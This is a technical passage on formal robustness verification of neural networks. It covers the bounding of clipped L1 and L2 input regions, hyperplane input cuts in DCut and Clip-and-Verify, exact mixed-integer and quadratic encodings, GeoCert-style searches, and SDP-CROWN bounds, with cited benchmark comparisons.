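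In general, the bound is a piecewise linear function of β, with breakpoints where the coefficient of some input becomes zero. Sorting the breakpoints is enough to find the best β, and the work grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. With several inequalities, the method gives each one its own multiplier and adjusts the multipliers one at a time. It may then not find the best bound, but any bound it returns is valid.

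This is much faster than a general solver when the computation runs on a graphics processor. In a comparison, one round took 0.0028 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds. Their average errors were similar, at 0.00085 and 0.0007 respectively.

#### An L1 ball clipped to a box

L1 balls around images usually need clipping to the valid pixel range, but the dual-norm formula doesn't account for that limit. It applies the whole budget to the pixel with the largest coefficient, which may push that pixel beyond black or white. The exact rule for the clipped ball moves pixels to their limits one at a time, in decreasing order of coefficient, until the budget runs out.

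Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) show how much clipping can matter in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*. Their region is the intersection of a box and a polytope resembling an L1 ball. In the polytope, each input's change is measured as a fraction of the distance from the centre to its limit, and these fractions can add up to at most t. The intersection is the smallest convex region that contains every point reachable by changing at most t inputs within their limits.

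In their example, the inputs y₁, y₂ and y₃ each range from −1 to 1, the centre is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and t is 2. The function to minimise is 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which equals 3.95 at the centre. Moving one input at a time from the centre to the limit that lowers the function most reduces it by 1.4 for y₁, 3 for y₂ and 11.55 for y₃.

| Region | Change that gives the minimum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Box alone | all three inputs move to their limits | −12 |
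| Polytope alone | y₃ moves twice the distance to its limit | −19.15 |
| Intersection | y₂ and y₃ move to their limits | −10.6 |

The function is the weighted sum of one neuron in a small network. Bounds over the intersection of the box and the polytope prove that the network's output is never negative, but bounds over either one alone do not.

The polytope gives the worst bound because its sharp corners stick out of the box. In high dimensions, the parts outside the box make up a vanishing share of the polytope's volume, but linear functions reach their extremes at corners. In tests on image classifiers, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved more cases with the plain box than with the polytope for t above 4, although the box had a far larger volume. A region's volume is thus a poor guide to how good the bounds over it are.

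### Cutting the input space with hyperplanes

Linear constraints also arise during verification when the region starts as a box. A first-layer ReLU switches on or off where its weighted sum is zero, which is a hyperplane in the input space (a line when there are two inputs). Cutting the region along that hyperplane gives two polytopes, and the ReLU stays on throughout one and off throughout the other.

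Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2021), use this geometry to bound the work of verifying networks with one hidden layer. N hyperplanes divide an n-dimensional space into at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n) pieces, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. The network is affine on each piece, so one linear program per piece is enough to check a linear output constraint. With 50 ReLUs and five inputs, there are at most about 2.4 million pieces, compared with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable activation patterns. Adding inequalities to the input polytope makes each program larger but doesn't increase the number of pieces.

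The limit still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It also doesn't directly apply to deeper networks, where a later ReLU's switching boundary can bend wherever an earlier ReLU switches.

#### One cut that replaces endless splitting

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses such cuts in a branch-and-bound verifier called DCut. Its motivating example is the network x + ReLU(y − x), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The network computes the larger of x and y, so its output never exceeds 1, but linear bounds over the whole square give an upper limit of 1.5.

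Splitting one input at a time doesn't close the gap in this example. Suppose we repeatedly halve the range of x, keeping the half next to 1, while y ranges from 0 to 1. After n halvings, the upper limit is (2ⁿ + 2)/(2ⁿ + 1), which is about 1.001 for n = 10. More halvings bring the upper limit closer to 1, but it always stays above 1 because the ReLU can still switch within the remaining piece.

Splitting the input region once, along the line y = x, solves the problem. The ReLU is on where y ≥ x, so the output is y, and off where y ≤ x, so the output is x. Neither x nor y can exceed 1.

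DCut works with ranges of independent inputs, so it has to describe each side of the cut as a box. It rotates the coordinate axes until one is perpendicular to the cut, and adds the rotation to the network as a linear layer. It then finds the range of each rotated coordinate by solving small linear programs that contain only the input variables and the cuts made so far.

The rotated box also includes points outside the original triangle, so in the example the upper limit over the box is still 1.5, even though the ReLU can no longer switch. DCut therefore records that the ReLU is on and repeats the calculation in the original coordinates, where the output is y and the upper limit is 1.

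For a neuron in a later layer, DCut may have only linear lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input, not the exact boundary. It then creates up to three pieces. In one, the lower bound is positive, so the neuron is on, and in another, the upper bound is negative, so the neuron is off. In the piece between them, the neuron may still switch.

#### Fewer pieces, but more work on each

On the collision-avoidance benchmark, Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that splits one input at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5 percent of cases. It verified 17,532 subproblems on one query, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal, and 64 on another, compared with 33,000.

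But DCut was faster in only 11.6 percent of cases. The researchers attribute this to the time it takes to solve the linear programs. About 91 percent of queries still took less than ten seconds, and the slowest took 146. The experiment isolates the effect of slanted cuts, but it doesn't show how they would perform in a current verifier. Hjort and Rezine suggest combining them with α,β-CROWN as future work.

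*Clip-and-Verify* already runs inside α,β-CROWN and avoids the rotation. It keeps the original box, stores the slanted inequalities separately, and uses them in two ways. The cheaper one shrinks the box around the remaining region. The more expensive one also uses the inequalities to tighten the bounds on individual neurons, with the multiplier method described above. The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time on three benchmarks in which the verifier splits the input region:

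| Benchmark | No clipping | Shrinking the box | Also tightening neuron bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 7.15 million, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| Stability of neural controllers (lsnc) | 142 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.33 million, 84 s |
| Networks in computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

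The more computationally intensive method always needs the fewest subproblems, but it is the fastest on only one of the three benchmarks. On the computer-systems networks, it removes few subproblems beyond those that shrinking the box removes, and it more than doubles the time. On the controllers, it removes more than nine-tenths of the subproblems that remain after shrinking the box, which saves more time than the extra computation takes.

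## Writing an L2 ball as an exact query

An L2 ball limits the Euclidean distance from a centre c to at most ε. Neither the distance nor the radius can be negative, so squaring both removes the square root without changing the region:

(x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)² ≤ ε²

This one inequality describes the ball exactly. It needs no auxiliary variables or on-or-off choices, but it multiplies each variable by itself, which linear arithmetic doesn't allow.

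Like an L1 ball, an L2 ball limits the combined change across all inputs, but it sums the squares of the changes, so small changes count for less. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, an L2 ball of radius 1 lets all 784 pixels of a digit image shift by 1/28 at once, which is about nine brightness levels. An L1 ball of the same radius would let them each shift by only a third of a level.

We can add the limits on valid pixels as before. If we write the region in normalised units, each term becomes σⱼ²(xⱼ − cⱼ)².

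The squared form also makes it easy to enter ε on the right-hand side instead of ε². For a radius of 0.25, the right-hand side should be 0.0625, and entering 0.25 doubles the radius to 0.5. For a radius of 4, entering 4 instead of 16 halves the radius to 2, so an unsatisfiable answer covers a smaller region than the user intended.

### Why linear inequalities can't describe the ball

Suppose that a finite list of linear inequalities described an L2 ball exactly in two or more dimensions. Every point on the ball's surface would then satisfy at least one inequality with equality, because otherwise we could move slightly outward without violating any of them. The surface has infinitely many points and the list is finite, so two surface points p and q must satisfy the same inequality, a·x ≤ b, with equality.

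Their midpoint satisfies the same equation, so any step from the midpoint in the direction of a leaves the region. But the squared distance from the centre to the midpoint is ε² − ¼‖p − q‖², which is less than ε², so the midpoint is strictly inside the ball and a small enough step stays inside. This contradiction shows that no such list exists. The argument fails with a single input because the surface has only two points, and the ball is an interval.

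Auxiliary variables made the L1 ball manageable, but they don't help with the L2 ball. Continuous auxiliary variables describe a projection of a polytope, which is another polytope. Binary variables add a finite choice between polytopes. A polytope inside the ball can touch the ball's surface only at the polytope's corners. Finitely many polytopes have finitely many corners, so they always leave part of the ball uncovered.

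### What the solver has to support

An SMT solver for linear real arithmetic can't accept the squared terms, so the query needs nonlinear real arithmetic, which allows polynomial equations and inequalities. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) noted that Reluplex, its successor Marabou and the verifier ERAN did not support the L2 norm at the time.

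General procedures for nonlinear arithmetic are far more powerful than this query requires. The classic one, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, divides the space into cells in which no polynomial changes sign, then tests a sample point from each cell. It treats the inside and outside of a ball the same way, although only the inside is convex, meaning that the segment between any two of its points stays inside. If we fix the activation pattern, the remaining constraints are linear and therefore convex too. Every local minimum of a convex function over a convex region is also a global minimum, so a solver can find it by moving downhill. A procedure built for arbitrary polynomials doesn't use convexity.

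Mixed-integer solvers use the ball's quadratic constraint. Adding it to the MILP encoding of a ReLU network gives a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP). Some solvers take the constraint in an equivalent form called a second-order cone, the set of pairs (t, d) where the vector d has length at most t. Setting t = ε and d = x − c gives the ball.

Branch and bound then works as before, except that each relaxed problem contains the quadratic constraint. Solving each one takes more computation than solving a linear program, partly because the interior-point methods that solvers use for cones are harder to restart from the previous subproblem's solution than the simplex algorithm is. Some solvers avoid this by approximating the ball with tangent planes that they add as needed.

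As with the L1 ball, reversing the inequality would make the constraint nonconvex. The solver would then have to split the input ranges as well as the ReLUs.

### Minimising the distance instead

We can keep every constraint linear by moving the squares into the objective. Instead of asking whether the ball contains an unsafe input, we ask how far the nearest unsafe input is from the centre:

- minimise (x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)²;
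- subject to the linear and on-or-off constraints that encode the network, and the unsafe condition.

This is a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP). The query is satisfiable if the minimum is at most ε², and unsatisfiable if the minimum is larger or no unsafe input exists. Tjeng and colleagues use this formulation to find the closest misclassified image in L2 distance, and note that it needs no auxiliary variables.

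In the running example, with the L2 ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), each activation pattern gives one quadratic program:

| Units on | Conditions on an unsafe input | Nearest unsafe input | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | ½x₁ + 1½x₂ ≥ 1.5, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ x₂ | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.125 |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, x₁ ≤ x₂ | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.125 |
| Second only | −½(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 1.5, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ ≥ x₂ | none | – |
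| Neither | 0 ≥ 1.5 | none | – |

The smallest squared distance is 1.125, which is more than 1, so the query is unsatisfiable. The nearest unsafe input is about 1.06 from the centre. Without the condition x₁ ≥ x₂, the first program would return (0.3, 0.9), at a squared distance of 0.9. This is a false counterexample because the real output there is 1.2.

Solving the MIQP to optimality finds the nearest unsafe input, which answers the query for every radius. To answer it for a single radius ε, the solver can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe input within ε or proves that every unsafe input is farther away.

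The limits l and u in the ReLU encoding only need to hold over the ball, even without a region constraint. Requiring them to hold for every valid input would make them loose. Limits that hold over the ball make the encoding exact at every point in it, which is enough to answer the query. Outside the ball, the encoding may exclude some inputs or give them the wrong output. A minimum above ε² therefore proves the query unsatisfiable but may not be the true squared distance to the nearest unsafe input.

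In the example, x₁ + x₂ is at most √2 over the ball. If we use that limit in the encoding, no point can satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, so the solver reports that the program has no solution. This answers the query correctly, but we no longer learn the distance of 1.06.

### One ball keeps the problem in NP

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For a verification query, the natural proof is a counterexample, since checking it only requires running the network and measuring the distance. But a counterexample might have coordinates that we can't write down exactly. In the running example, every number in the query is rational, but the largest output, √2, occurs at the point (√½, √½), whose coordinates are irrational.

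The nearest unsafe input avoids this problem. Suppose that the weights, the centre, ε² and the numbers in the unsafe condition are all rational (fractions of whole numbers), and that the unsafe condition is linear and uses ≥ or ≤, not strict inequalities. The argument has four steps:

1. For each activation pattern, the unsafe inputs form a polyhedron defined by linear inequalities with rational coefficients.
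2. If the polyhedron isn't empty, it has a unique point x* nearest to the centre. Some of the inequalities may hold as equations at x*. If none do, x* is the centre itself.
3. Otherwise, write those equations as Ax = b, leaving out any that follow from the others. Then x* is the nearest solution of Ax = b to c, which is x* = c + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(b − Ac). This formula uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so x* is rational. The number of digits it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the query.
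4. If the ball contains any unsafe input with this activation pattern, it also contains x*, because x* is at least as close to the centre.

So every satisfiable query has a counterexample short enough to write down and check exactly. In the running example, applying the formula to x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 gives (0.75, 0.75), which would be the counterexample for any radius of at least √1.125.

Queries over a single L2 ball are NP-complete too, because queries over boxes are NP-complete and we can turn any query over the box with inputs between 0 and 1 into a query over a ball. To do this, we add a layer at the input that computes ReLU(xⱼ) − ReLU(xⱼ − 1) for each input. This layer leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and clips all others to the nearer limit. If the ball contains the whole box, the layer's outputs over the ball are exactly the points of the box, so the two queries have the same answer.

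A direct algorithm can also answer the query by solving one quadratic program for each activation pattern. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan proved in 1979 that convex quadratic programs with linear constraints can be solved in polynomial time, so, as with linear regions, the exponential running time comes entirely from the number of patterns.

#### Several balls at once

The argument doesn't carry over directly when an input must lie in several balls. If we minimise the distance to one centre, the other balls remain as quadratic constraints, and the nearest point may have irrational coordinates. For example, the point of the unit disc around (0, 0) nearest to (1, 1) is (√½, √½).

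A different objective solves this problem when all the balls restrict the same inputs. For each ball, we subtract the squared radius from the squared distance between the input x and the centre. An input lies in every ball exactly when the largest of these differences is at most zero. Each difference is the same sum of squares, x₁² + … + xₙ², plus a linear function of x that depends on the ball. We can therefore introduce one variable s, require it to be at least as large as each linear function, and minimise x₁² + … + xₙ² + s. All the constraints are linear again, and a convex quadratic program of this kind has a rational solution.

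This works only because the squared parts match. They don't match if one ball limits changes to a camera image and another limits changes to radar readings, or if the regions are ellipsoids of different shapes. Such a query can still go to an MIQCP solver, but this argument no longer shows that it is in NP.

### What exact L2 queries cost

Kim and Luedtke more recently compared two ways of writing the L2 ball for binarized networks, using a single integer program that covers all the possible wrong labels. The first directly constrains the sum of the squares of xⱼ − cⱼ. The second keeps the auxiliary variables dⱼ from the L1 encoding, but limits the sum of their squares to ε² rather than their sum to ε. Both describe the same ball, for the same reason as in the L1 case. The second has more variables and constraints, yet it performed better in preliminary tests. Kim and Luedtke don't explain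 why or say by how much, so both forms are worth trying on a new problem.

The main tests used a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, and a limit of one hour per query. The basic integer program took an average of 78.1 seconds on 47 L-infinity queries and 311.6 seconds on 17 L2 queries. The two sets used different radii, which the researchers chose by searching for difficult cases, so these averages don't isolate the effect of the quadratic constraint.

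Kim and Luedtke added a preparatory step called variable fixing, which computes the range of each neuron's weighted sum and fixes the neuron's output if the sum can't change sign. It uses the ball to compute the ranges in the first layer, then uses the outputs it has already fixed to compute the ranges in later layers. The first layer needs no solver because all its weights are −1, 0 or 1, so the sum changes most when the L2 perturbation is spread as evenly as possible over the pixels with nonzero weights.

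| | L-infinity, 49 queries | L2, 22 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without fixing | 98.6 s | 1,215.6 s |
| Average time with fixing | 100.6 s | 9.3 s |
| Solved without fixing | 38 | 12 |
| Solved with fixing | 37 | 22 |
| Average search nodes without fixing | 1,298 | 9,844 |
| Average search nodes with fixing | 1,265 | 0.8 |

For L2, fixing made the solver about 130 times faster and almost eliminated the search. For L-infinity, it made no useful difference.

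The size of the regions probably explains this. Without fixing, the largest radius the solver could verify averaged 0.051 for L2 and 0.026 for L-infinity. If a neuron has a nonzero weight for all 784 pixels, then by the dual-norm formula an L2 change of 0.051 can move its sum by at most 28 × 0.051, or about 1.4. An L-infinity change of 0.026 can move it by up to 784 × 0.026, or about 20, before we account for the valid pixel range. Far fewer neurons can therefore change sign in the L2 ball, but the basic program doesn't use this because its constants allow for every valid image.

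With fixing, the average L2 radius that the method could verify rose from 0.051 to 0.247. Adding inequalities that link pairs of neurons raised it to 0.312. The larger radii also made the queries harder. Of 49 L2 queries, fixing alone solved 35, in an average of 66.3 seconds, and fixing with the added inequalities solved 42, in an average of 41.5 seconds.

#### When preparation helps only L-infinity

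Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, reported almost the opposite pattern for ReLU networks. They observed that the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues is exact for L1, L2 and L-infinity, but is practical only because of a preparatory step that simplifies the problem, and that this step is effective only for L-infinity. Croce and Hein therefore used the method only for L-infinity, and a faster but inexact bounding method for L1 and L2.

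Their results for a digit classifier trained to resist all three kinds of change show this effect. For an L-infinity radius of 0.1, attacks showed that 12.4 percent of the test images were misclassified or vulnerable, and the verifier proved the rest safe. For an L2 radius of 0.3, attacks succeeded on 6.2 percent, but the bounding method could not rule out errors on 10.4 percent, which left about 4 percent of the images undecided.

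Interval arithmetic probably accounts for much of the difference, because its bounds are too loose for an L2 ball, as they are for an L1 ball. It allows the sum of 784 pixels to change by up to 784ε, when the true limit for the L2 ball is 28ε, so many ReLUs that are always on or always off appear able to switch. Fromherz and colleagues also note that L2 verification can't use interval bounds as effectively.

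Kim and Luedtke's results show that L2 queries can benefit greatly from preparation that uses the ball itself, as the dual-norm formula does for the first layer of a ReLU network. A tool that accepts a quadratic constraint but computes its bounds over the surrounding box gives the same answers, but more slowly.

### Searching outward from the centre

We can also answer an exact L2 query without a mixed-integer program, by searching the polytopes into which the activation patterns divide the input space. We start in the polytope that contains the centre of the ball and move outward through neighbouring polytopes until we find an unsafe input or have covered the whole ball.

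GeoCert, from Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, does this in order of distance. It keeps a queue of the facets of the polytopes it has reached, sorted by their distance from the centre. At each step, it removes the nearest facet from the queue:

1. If the facet lies on the decision boundary, where the network's label changes, the search stops. The distance to the facet is the largest radius at which the network is safe.
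2. Otherwise, the search crosses the facet into the neighbouring polytope, unless it has already been there, and adds that polytope's facets to the queue.

The procedure resembles inflating a ball until it first touches the decision boundary. It relies on a proof by Jordan and colleagues that these polytopes meet only along whole faces. Each facet therefore separates at most two polytopes, and crossing it usually switches exactly one ReLU. Restricting the inputs to valid pixel values preserves this structure.

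The norm affects the search only through the distances to facets. Finding each distance means solving a linear program for L-infinity and, for L2, a convex quadratic program with linear constraints, the same kind of problem as in the NP argument. In a query with a fixed radius, the search can stop as soon as the nearest facet in the queue is more than ε away. If time runs out earlier, the network is still proved safe within the distance reached so far.

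#### Replacing quadratic programs with projections

Solving a quadratic program for every facet is slow. Fast Geometric Projections, by Fromherz and colleagues, instead measures the distance from the ball's center c to the whole hyperplane that contains the facet. For a hyperplane w·x + b = 0, this distance is |w·c + b| divided by the length of w, so a graphics processor can compute many of them at once.

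The hyperplane containing a facet is never farther from the centre than the facet itself, so the method may visit some polytopes outside the ball but can't miss any that reach into it. If the ball contained a counterexample, the straight line to it from the centre would stay inside the ball and cross a series of neighbouring polytopes, which the search would visit. If the search finishes without finding a decision boundary within distance ε of the centre, the network is therefore safe throughout the ball.

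The shortcut can leave a query undecided at decision boundaries. If the hyperplane containing a boundary is within ε, the method finds the nearest point on it and runs the network there. If the point is a valid image and the network gives it a different label, it is a counterexample. If the label doesn't change, the point lies outside the current polytope, and the method returns "unknown" because the part of the boundary inside the polytope may or may not reach the ball. It also returns "unknown" if the point isn't a valid image.

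This happens in the running example, with y = 1.5 as the decision boundary. Both units receive an input of 0 at the centre, and the method counts such units as on, so it starts with the formula y = ½x₁ + 1½x₂. The line where this formula equals 1.5 is about 0.95 from the centre, within the radius of 1. Its nearest point is (0.3, 0.9), the false counterexample from the earlier quadratic program, where the real output is 1.2. Fast Geometric Projections therefore returns "unknown". GeoCert considers only the part of the line inside the polytope, where the point nearest the centre is (0.75, 0.75), and proves that the query is unsatisfiable.

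The method can also continue searching after an inconclusive projection and may find a real counterexample elsewhere. With a radius of 1.1, for example, it would move on to the region where only the first unit is on. There the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and its nearest point, (0.75, 0.75), is a counterexample. If the search finds nothing, the answer is still "unknown". Fromherz and colleagues suggest that a constraint solver could settle these cases, which would make the method complete but slower.

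#### The 2020 comparison

Fromherz and colleagues compared their method with GeoCert and the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They used 100 digit images, an L2 radius of 0.25 and a limit of 120 seconds per image. The smallest network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons each:

| Method | Median time | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Unknown | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
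| Fast Geometric Projections | 0.012 s | 87 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| GeoCert | 10.99 s | 82 | 9 | – | 9 |
| Mixed-integer program | 97.02 s | 58 | 9 | – | 33 |

Projections were about 900 times faster than GeoCert and left fewer images undecided, even with the four "unknown" answers counted as undecided. But these results are now dated, and they come from a network with only 60 ReLUs. On a network with nine layers of 20 neurons, projections timed out on 37 images, GeoCert on 80 and the mixed-integer program on all 100.

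Training affected running time more than network size did. One clothing classifier had 20 layers of 100 neurons and was trained to keep the boundaries between polytopes far from the training images. On this network, projections took a median of 0.057 seconds and never timed out, although seven answers were "unknown". The search visits only the polytopes near the ball, so it can be fast on a large network if few polytopes are nearby. GeoCert still timed out on half of the images for this network.

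The same study shows how much easier L-infinity queries were for the tools of the time. On the smallest digit classifier, with an L-infinity radius of 0.01, GeoCert's median time was 0.36 seconds. ERAN, using bound propagation with a constraint solver as a fallback, resolved all 100 images with a median of 0.017 seconds. The L2 and L-infinity balls allow similar changes to a sum that gives all 784 pixels equal weight, 28 × 0.25 = 7 for L2 and 784 × 0.01 = 7.84 for L-infinity, though the regions aren't equivalent. The projection method was less decisive for L-infinity, with six "unknown" answers, partly because a hyperplane can have many nearest points in that norm and the method tries only one.

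When a complete search is too slow, a version of the method that explores the nearest polytopes first can still prove safety within a smaller radius. On a clothing classifier with three layers of 1,000 neurons, it proved an average radius of 0.083 in 60 seconds. FastLin, an early bound-propagation method, took less than two seconds but proved an average radius of 0.021.

Later work on GeoCert reduced the number of polytopes to explore. According to Fromherz and colleagues, a hierarchical version by Lim, Urtasun and Yumer was up to ten times faster, but it still solved quadratic programs. Larger networks usually require inexact methods such as SDP-CROWN, which computes guaranteed bounds over the L2 ball.

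## Replacing a region by one the solver handles

If a solver can't accept a region, or takes too long on it, we can give it a simpler region instead. An outer approximation contains the original region, and an inner approximation lies inside it. Two of the four possible answers carry over to the original query:

| Region given to the solver | Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Outer approximation | The property holds on the original region | Unsettled: the counterexample may be spurious |
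| Inner approximation | Unsettled: an unsafe input may lie outside the inner region | The counterexample is real |

When an outer approximation yields a counterexample, we check whether the point lies in the original region. For an L2 ball, this only takes a distance calculation. The counterexample is real if the point is in the ball; otherwise the query is still open and we need a tighter outer region. An unsatisfiable answer on an inner approximation gives us no point to check, so we have to enlarge the inner region or switch to an outer one.

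In the running example, suppose the original region is the disc of radius 1. The square around it contains the unsafe point (1, 1), but this point is √2 from the centre, so it is spurious. If we lower the threshold from 1.5 to 1.4, an inner approximation decides the query, because the square of radius 0.7 fits inside the disc and the output at its corner (0.7, 0.7) is exactly 1.4.

### Swapping one ball for another

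For any change d to n inputs, the three norms satisfy

‖d‖∞ ≤ ‖d‖₂ ≤ ‖d‖₁, with ‖d‖₂ ≤ √n ‖d‖∞, ‖d‖₁ ≤ √n ‖d‖₂ and ‖d‖₁ ≤ n ‖d‖∞.

The norms are equal when only one input changes, and they differ most when every input changes by the same amount. These inequalities give the largest ball of each shape that fits inside a ball of radius ε, and the smallest that fits around it:

| Original region, radius ε | L1 ball | L2 ball | Box |
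|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ball | – | inside: ε/√n, around: ε | inside: ε/n, around: ε |
| L2 ball | inside: ε, around: √n ε | – | inside: ε/√n, around: ε |
| Box | inside: ε, around: nε | inside: ε, around: √n ε | – |

For a digit image with 784 pixels, √n is 28. The corners of a box of radius 0.1 are at an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L1 distance of 78.4 from its center. Proving this box safe with a tool for L2 balls would require a ball of radius 2.8, about 11 times the radius that Fromherz and colleagues used in their tests. A proof for the box also covers the L2 ball of radius 0.1, but the verifier has to rule out unsafe inputs up to 28 times as far from the center as the ball's surface.

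The volumes differ far more than the distances. The L2 ball inscribed in a box fills 79 percent of the box in two dimensions, 52 percent in three and 0.25 percent in ten. In 784 dimensions, it fills about 10⁻⁸⁸⁹ of the box.

Volume is a poor predictor of the bounds, as in the tests by Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen. By the dual-norm formula, a weighted sum that depends on a single pixel can fall equally far over the box and the ball, while one that weights all 784 pixels equally can fall 28 times as far over the box as over the ball. For weights drawn at random from a normal distribution, the ratio is about 22.

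### How bound propagation puts a box around the ball

A verifier may replace an L2 ball by a box internally, even if it accepts the ball as input. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace this to how bound propagation treats ReLUs. The dual-norm formula is exact for a linear function of the input. But to pass bounds through a layer of ReLUs, bound propagation draws a line above or below the graph of each unit, using only that unit's range. The lines must hold for every combination of values in those ranges, including combinations that no input in the ball can produce.

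Consider a lower bound on −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) over the unit disc, an example that Chiu and colleagues illustrate. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, so bound propagation uses ReLU(xᵢ) ≤ ½xᵢ + ½ for each unit and gets

−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) ≥ −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the disc is −1.71. Using the box for this last step too would give −2. The true minimum is −√2, or about −1.41.

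Writing ReLU(x) as ½x + ½|x| shows where the loss comes from. The function splits into a linear part, −½x₁ − ½x₂, and a remainder, −½(|x₁| + |x₂|). The remainder can fall to −1 over the box, but only to −½√2, or about −0.71, over the disc. Using −½√2 instead of −1 makes the bound exactly −√2.

With n units instead of two, the constant is n/2 for the box and √n/2 for the ball, so the box's constant is √n times larger. This is the worst case, and some queries lose no precision. In the running example, only one of the two ReLUs can raise y, so there are no combinations to consider, and bound propagation found the exact maximum of √2 over the disc.

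### SDP-CROWN: one extra parameter per layer

Semidefinite programming (SDP) can account for these combinations. It optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, and in verification the matrix entries stand for products of pairs of neuron values. A layer of n neurons needs about n² such entries, and the running time grows roughly with the cube of n. According to Chiu and colleagues, this makes the usual SDP methods impractical for networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

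SDP-CROWN uses the same theory to derive a formula that ordinary bound propagation can evaluate. Suppose the values x entering a layer of ReLUs lie in an L2 ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ, and we want a lower bound on c·ReLU(x), a weighted sum of the outputs. The theorem states that for any slopes g and any λ > 0,

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h, with h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ)

and φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

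Chiu and colleagues prove this through the dual of a semidefinite program, but we can also check it directly:

1. Inside the ball, ρ² − ‖x − x̂‖² is at least zero. Subtracting ½λ times this quantity from c·ReLU(x) − g·x can therefore only lower it.
2. Expanding the square leaves the constant −½λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) plus a separate term for each unit, so we can minimise the terms one at a time.
3. If xᵢ is positive, its term is ½λxᵢ² + (cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ)xᵢ. If xᵢ is negative, its term is ½λxᵢ² + (gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ)|xᵢ|. The smaller of the two minima is −φᵢ²/(2λ).
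4. Adding the minima to the constant gives h.

In the two-unit example, c = (−1, −1), the centre is 0 and ρ = 1. With the slopes g = (−½, −½) from bound propagation, both φᵢ are −½, so h = −½(λ + 1/(2λ)). The best choice is λ = √½, which gives h = −√½, the constant of about −0.71 found above. Chiu and colleagues prove that when the ball is centred at zero, the best λ always gives the best possible constant for the chosen slopes. They do not prove this for other centres.

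The method takes its slopes from α-CROWN, a form of bound propagation that adjusts the lines under the ReLUs to improve the final bound. It replaces only the constants, with one λ per layer, and uses gradients to tune the λs and slopes together.

The method also needs a ball that contains the values entering each later layer. The ball's radius is ρ multiplied by the spectral norms of the weight matrices up to that layer, so the balls stay small only if these norms are small. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

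#### Results on a large image classifier

The largest test used ConvLarge, a classifier for CIFAR-10 images with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The L2 radius was 8/255, or about 0.03, and the test covered 200 images. Verified accuracy means the same as certified accuracy in the competition results:

| Method | Verified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
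| β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound | 5.0% | 289 s |
| BICCOS, which also adds cutting planes | 6.0% | 282 s |
| Naive Lipschitz bound | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |

Attacks succeeded often enough to show that no method could exceed 72.5 percent, so SDP-CROWN left 9 percentage points undecided.

The naive Lipschitz bound caps how far the output can move by multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers, and uses no other information about the network. It still beat branch and bound by a wide margin, partly because Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks to keep these norms small. The comparison therefore favours methods that rely on spectral norms, including SDP-CROWN.

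On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at an L2 radius of 1, SDP-CROWN verified fewer images than two slower methods. It verified 32.5 percent, taking 2.5 seconds per image. GCP-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with cutting planes, verified 41 percent at 173 seconds per image. A full semidefinite program verified 53 percent, one percentage point below the limit set by attacks, but took about 18 minutes per image.

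#### Networks without small spectral norms

A layer's weights usually turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. For example, a layer that computes ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 1½x₁ − ½x₂ turns the unit disc into an ellipse with half-widths of 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest disc that contains this ellipse is 2.6 times as wide as the ellipse in its narrow direction. SDP-CROWN can also use ellipsoids aligned with the coordinate axes, but these also fit a tilted ellipse poorly, and the excess can grow from layer to layer.

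*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* keeps the tilted shape instead of enclosing it. It also adjusts the slopes g freely, while the original method takes them from α-CROWN. On ConvLarge, this raised verified accuracy from 63.5 to 66.5 percent, and adding branch and bound raised it to 70.5 percent.

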